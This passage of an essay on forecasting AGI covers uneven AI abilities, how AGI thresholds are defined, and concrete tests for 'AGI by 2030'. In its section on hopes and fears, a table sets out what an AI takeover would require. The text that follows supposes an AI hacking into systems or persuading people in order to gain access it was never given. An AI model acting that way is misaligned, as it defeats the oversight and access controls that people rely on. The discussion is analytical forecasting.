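*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization RAND, has the best reply to the second premise. Language models drafted most of the report, and Gopal Sarma and three colleagues directed and checked the work. The reply is that if AGI means performing all tasks at the level of a human expert, the definition stays coherent however uneven progress is. Uneven progress just means that AI hasn't reached that level on some tasks yet.

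This works because the threshold doesn't require adding up scores. Fourati's totals for GPT-5, 58% and 24%, depended on the method of averaging. Once a machine is at least as good as experts at every single task, it scores at least as high overall whatever weights anyone chooses. Even a supporter of the profile account can accept this.

The date for "all tasks" is then the latest of the dates for the individual tasks:

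*T* = max(*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ)

When machines take over some tasks, people can move to others, as Kapoor and Narayanan point out in AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, people have no tasks left to move to. The date when that happens therefore matters in its own right, and a forecast about mathematics or driving doesn't establish it.

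However, we can infer very little from the date about the years before it. Sarma and colleagues concede that a system ahead of people in 80% of fields might be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% contains. For example, two systems might each beat experts in 80 of 100 fields. In the other 20, the first can handle tasks half as long as the work requires, so it needs one doubling of its time horizon. The second is the same in 19 of them, but in the last it can handle only a thousandth of the required length, so it needs ten doublings. If horizons double every seven months, the first system's successors will handle tasks of the required length in all 100 fields after seven months, and the second's after almost six years.

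*From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists as an open question whether jaggedness is a basic property of AI or only an effect of comparing AI with people. The answer makes no difference for this threshold, because a gap that appears only in comparison with people still matters to a forecast of when AI will match them.

The date is an equally poor guide to the years afterwards. Sarma and colleagues separate three events: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; people start using it widely; and it begins to change productivity, jobs or national security on a large scale. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right. Such differences affect policy advice, as in 2024 policy exercises where participants gave very different advice depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they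 had.

Kapoor and Narayanan would stop treating AGI as a milestone. They contrast it with the first atomic bomb, which was unmistakable and changed the world at once. When OpenAI released o3 in 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI, while others saw only a small improvement. Kapoor and Narayanan are probably right that a company's announcement of AGI will settle nothing. But a threshold can matter even if nobody notices the day it is crossed, as when most of a country's people first live in cities. So a single date is a legitimate forecast, and it misleads mainly when people assume the important effects will begin then.

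### What this does to early and late dates

Much of the evidence for early dates comes from work that a computer can check. In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, Helen Toner of Georgetown University describes a colleague who manages their research center's finances, a job that Toner says isn't the peak of human intellect. The colleague has to use several clumsy online systems, work from written guidance that is partly out of date, and know whom to ask for an exception and whether to email or phone them. No one can paste all of this into an AI model the way a programmer can paste in a whole codebase. Toner expects AI to stay uneven for other reasons too. For example, some users have opponents who will try to trick their AI, and an event planner who works mostly at a desk still does better after walking around the venue.

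METR's time horizons are good evidence about AI's ability to do software work, but much weaker evidence about its ability to do the work of a university finance office. Anyone who expects AI to master both by 2028 needs a separate argument for the finance work.

In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Kokotajlo and his colleagues predicted that AI would start to improve itself within two to ten years, and that the resulting models would make irrelevant any calculations about what AI can't do. Even then, a finance office would have to let the automated researchers find out how the office works.

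Arguments for late dates often rely on AI lacking abilities that the predicted event doesn't require. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI* cites AI's weakness on puzzles that people find easy, and its failure to see that an event in 2025 couldn't have caused one in 2024. Part of this evidence is out of date. Sarma and colleagues report that by February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored about 85% on ARC-AGI-2, one of the two puzzle tests the post mentions. Even if all the weaknesses had remained, they might not have stopped AI from automating AI research, because a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) doesn't have to count coffee mugs or clean a kitchen.

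Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that an intelligence explosion will happen, but they think AGI could arrive long before AI can improve itself, or long after, and they want early-warning systems for self-improvement in particular. Sarma and colleagues warn that dangerous abilities in hacking or biology could arrive before AGI, however it is defined. Several leading companies already base their safety policies on specific abilities of this kind. So someone who expects high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in 2060 can't infer that the 2030s will be uneventful.

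People may choose their evidence to suit their outlook. In *On Jaggedness*, Coey (2026) observes that some people judge AI by its best performance and others by its worst, and that this choice seems closely tied to how capable they think AI is overall. The two need not go together, since a pessimist about AI's abilities could start from its best proofs and argue that even these will change little. The right choice between best and worst performance depends on whether anyone will check the output.

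### What hopes and fears depend on

The fourth step concerns predictions about whether AI will turn out well or badly. Kapoor and Narayanan distinguish an AI's capability (how well it solves the tasks people set it) from its power to change the world. They think Amodei's description of "powerful AI" conflates the two. Proving a theorem takes only capability, but ordering materials or directing experiments also requires people's permission. In their example, however capable an AI is, it can't do a medical researcher's whole job if society won't let it run large experiments on patients.

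The same questions apply to hopeful and worried predictions alike.

| Predicted outcome | Abilities | Resources | Permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cures for many diseases | Understanding disease, designing drugs and trials | Laboratories, volunteers, years of follow-up | Approval from regulators, consent from patients |
| An intelligence explosion | Research judgment as well as coding | Computing power for experiments | A company's decision to let AI choose and run its experiments |
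| Mass unemployment | Nearly all the tasks in many jobs, done reliably | Cheap computing, and robots for physical work | Acceptance by employers, customers and the law |
| A takeover by AI | Long-term planning, hacking, deceiving or persuading people | Computers, money, and people or robots to act for it | Access to important systems, given or stolen |

The last entry in the table is a problem for Kapoor and Narayanan, who hold that people can choose how much power AI gets. An AI that is excellent at finding flaws in software might break into systems that nobody meant to open to it, and a persuasive one might convince someone to let it in. An AI could then use its abilities to gain access it had not been given. Kapoor and Narayanan expect businesses to have strong reasons not to use AI without adequate oversight, and they want regulation to strengthen those reasons. Their expectation seems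 plausible for a bank, but less so for a company racing to build the next model.

Unevenness may also delay the benefits of AI more than some of its harms. A hospital has to do every part of its work properly, while a criminal can pick the one kind of attack that an AI is good at. Taking over a country would require a wider range of abilities, because whoever did it would also have to keep the power stations running. An AI with large gaps in its abilities could do serious damage and still be unable to govern.

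*Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) also challenges the idea that intelligence is a general power. It argues that the species that have survived longest lack general intelligence, that mass extinctions haven't spared cleverer species, and that only general intelligence creates new threats to the species that has it. If the goal is to survive for hundreds of millions of years, general intelligence has not yet been shown to help. This argument usefully corrects the assumption that more intelligence is always better. But it does little to reassure anyone who fears AI, since a species that can threaten its own existence must be very powerful.

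### Whether to stop aiming at AGI

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) propose a more drastic remedy in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They describe six traps for researchers and argue that talk of AGI makes all of them worse. Researchers assume they share a goal because they use the same word. They run experiments on ideas too vague to test, and they treat choices about values as technical ones. They adopt goals because of money or luck. They use "generality", a word with at least eight meanings in machine learning, to put off deciding what a system is for. They also leave out the communities and academic fields that their work affects.

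They recommend stating goals much more specifically, pursuing many goals by many methods, and giving more people a say in choosing the goals. Computing power, for example, could go to a wider range of projects instead of mostly to AGI. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) also proposes moving away from AGI, for the simpler reason that people aren't truly general and are still very useful, so AI doesn't need to be general to be powerful.

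Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also present the case for keeping the term, which is that better definitions might avoid the traps. They discuss Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" as a serious attempt at one. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, this scheme rates how well a system performs separately from how many things it can do, so people who disagree about AGI can at least find out which of the two they disagree about. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues can't rule out that such efforts will succeed, but they argue that people like AGI as a goal because it promises a unifying vision, which conflicts with having many goals. They also argue that the word now carries too much hype for a careful definition to fix. If the field must have one overall goal, they suggest benefiting human beings.

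That suggestion is weak, because people disagree at least as much about what benefits human beings as they do about AGI. The advice to be specific is much better, and it applies to forecasts as well as research. But forecasters can't drop AGI just because researchers should choose other goals. Several of the world's richest companies are trying to build it, so it is reasonable to ask whether and when they will succeed.

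### "AGI by 2030", rewritten

Making "AGI by 2030" specific requires splitting it into separate forecasts, each with its own test. The five forecasts in the table all have a deadline of December 31, 2029. Their numbers are illustrative, and stricter or looser ones would also be reasonable.

| Ability | Setting | Required reliability | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | A leading AI company, for six months, with no person choosing the experiments | Outside experts, not knowing which is which, rate the results as highly as those of a top human team with the same computing power | The human team's pay |
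| Learning an office's unwritten rules | Finance offices at 20 universities that the AI has never worked for, for six months | No more serious errors than experienced staff make | The staff's pay |
| Seeing | 1,000 unpublished questions about everyday photographs | Right on all four tries as often as the median adult | $1 a question |
| Handling objects | Cleaning the kitchens of 100 homes that the robot has never seen | 95 satisfied owners, with no remote help from people | A local cleaner's price |
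| Widespread use | The US economy | Official figures show growth of at least 4% a year in both 2028 and 2029 | None |

Some disagreements disappear at this point. One person may believe in "AGI by 2030" because of the first row and another may reject it because of the fourth, even if they could give the same probability for every row. The third row may not divide the camps much. Models are still poor at counting objects in a picture, but they have improved quickly on so many tests that even a skeptic might expect them to pass this one.

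People who agree about the technology can still disagree on the fifth row. In 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who worked on *AI 2027*, wrote an article with Kapoor and Narayanan for Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expected AI to transform the world radically within a decade, while Kapoor and Narayanan expected gradual economic growth. But all five agreed that AI might still fail at routine tasks in 2029 and that its economic impact would rival the internet's, according to an online summary of the article (Kapoor et al., 2025). These shared expectations are compatible with failing the fifth test, because Kapoor and Narayanan think the internet hardly affected economic growth.

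The disagreement between Kokotajlo and Erdil about what happens after AI passes the test in the first row mostly remains. Forecasters can isolate it by estimating how likely AI is to pass the finance-office test by the end of 2029 if it passes the research test by the end of 2027, and how likely if it doesn't. Suppose one forecaster answers 90% and 40%, and another answers 45% and 35%. Their answers differ little if AI doesn't pass the research test, so they mainly disagree about how far skill at research carries over to other work. Results from the finance offices could provide evidence on that by 2029. Sarma and colleagues also recommend conditional forecasts, though mainly to show governments how a policy would change the outcome.

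The tests also won't resolve disagreements about the longer run. Even if a robot cleans 95 kitchens, people can still disagree about whether technology as a whole will keep accelerating in the 2040s, which Fisher and Severini think is one of the questions that divide the camps. Nor will the tests show whether any of these results would be good.

Three years is a long time for forecasters to wait to see whether they were right. Sarma and colleagues propose tournaments on milestones six to 24 months away, so that forecasters can learn from their mistakes. They cite a 2021–2023 experiment in which machine-learning researchers became better calibrated in the second year while superforecasters kept underestimating progress. For the finance offices, an early milestone might be the AI working under supervision for a month at one university. Sarma and colleagues also warn against letting any milestone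 trigger policy automatically, since AI has passed many remarkable ones without much change in policy.

### Moving the goalposts

Readers could object that skeptics have added kitchens and finance offices to the list because AI has passed the older tests. This is partly true. People treated chess as a pinnacle of human intellect until computers mastered it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel recall that the AI pioneer John McCarthy reputedly complained, "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore."

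But broad tests, such as asking for a robot that can clean a kitchen, go back to the standard of the early forecasts. Simon's 1965 forecast covered any work that people can do. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, predicted that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes this list, which includes both physical and social skills.

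Enthusiasts also change the definition of AGI, usually in ways that make it easier to reach. Toner notes that over the past few years many people have gone from defining AGI as AI that can do everything a human can to defining it as AI that can do nearly all cognitive tasks, which leaves out a huge amount of work. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, has suggested that some current models are already a kind of AGI, pointing out that Anthropic's model Claude codes about as well as the company's top engineers. It also warns that companies tend to build the best features of their own models into their definitions.

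To avoid the charge, a supporter of a broad account has to specify in advance the tasks, the people the AI has to match, the acceptable error rate and price, and who will judge. A supporter of the ecological account also has to say how far people may rearrange the AI's surroundings. For example, they should say whether an AI still passes if a university rewrites all its guidance so that the AI can follow it. Either answer is defensible if they choose it in 2026, but not if they choose it in 2029 after seeing the result. Anyone who later decides that the list of tasks left out an important ability can make a new forecast, but they should still score the old one.

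Skeptics should also say in advance how much a success would change their minds. Suppose a skeptic gives human-level AI a 20% chance by 2035, citing current AI's poor counting as a reason. The skeptic thinks AI has an even chance of passing a counting test in the next year, and would drop to 15% if it failed. The skeptic must then rise to 25% if it passes, because the two equally likely estimates have to average 20%. Someone who would stay at 20% either way can't use the test as evidence. Likewise, an enthusiast who took OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof as a sign that AGI was near should have lowered their estimate if there had been no proof.
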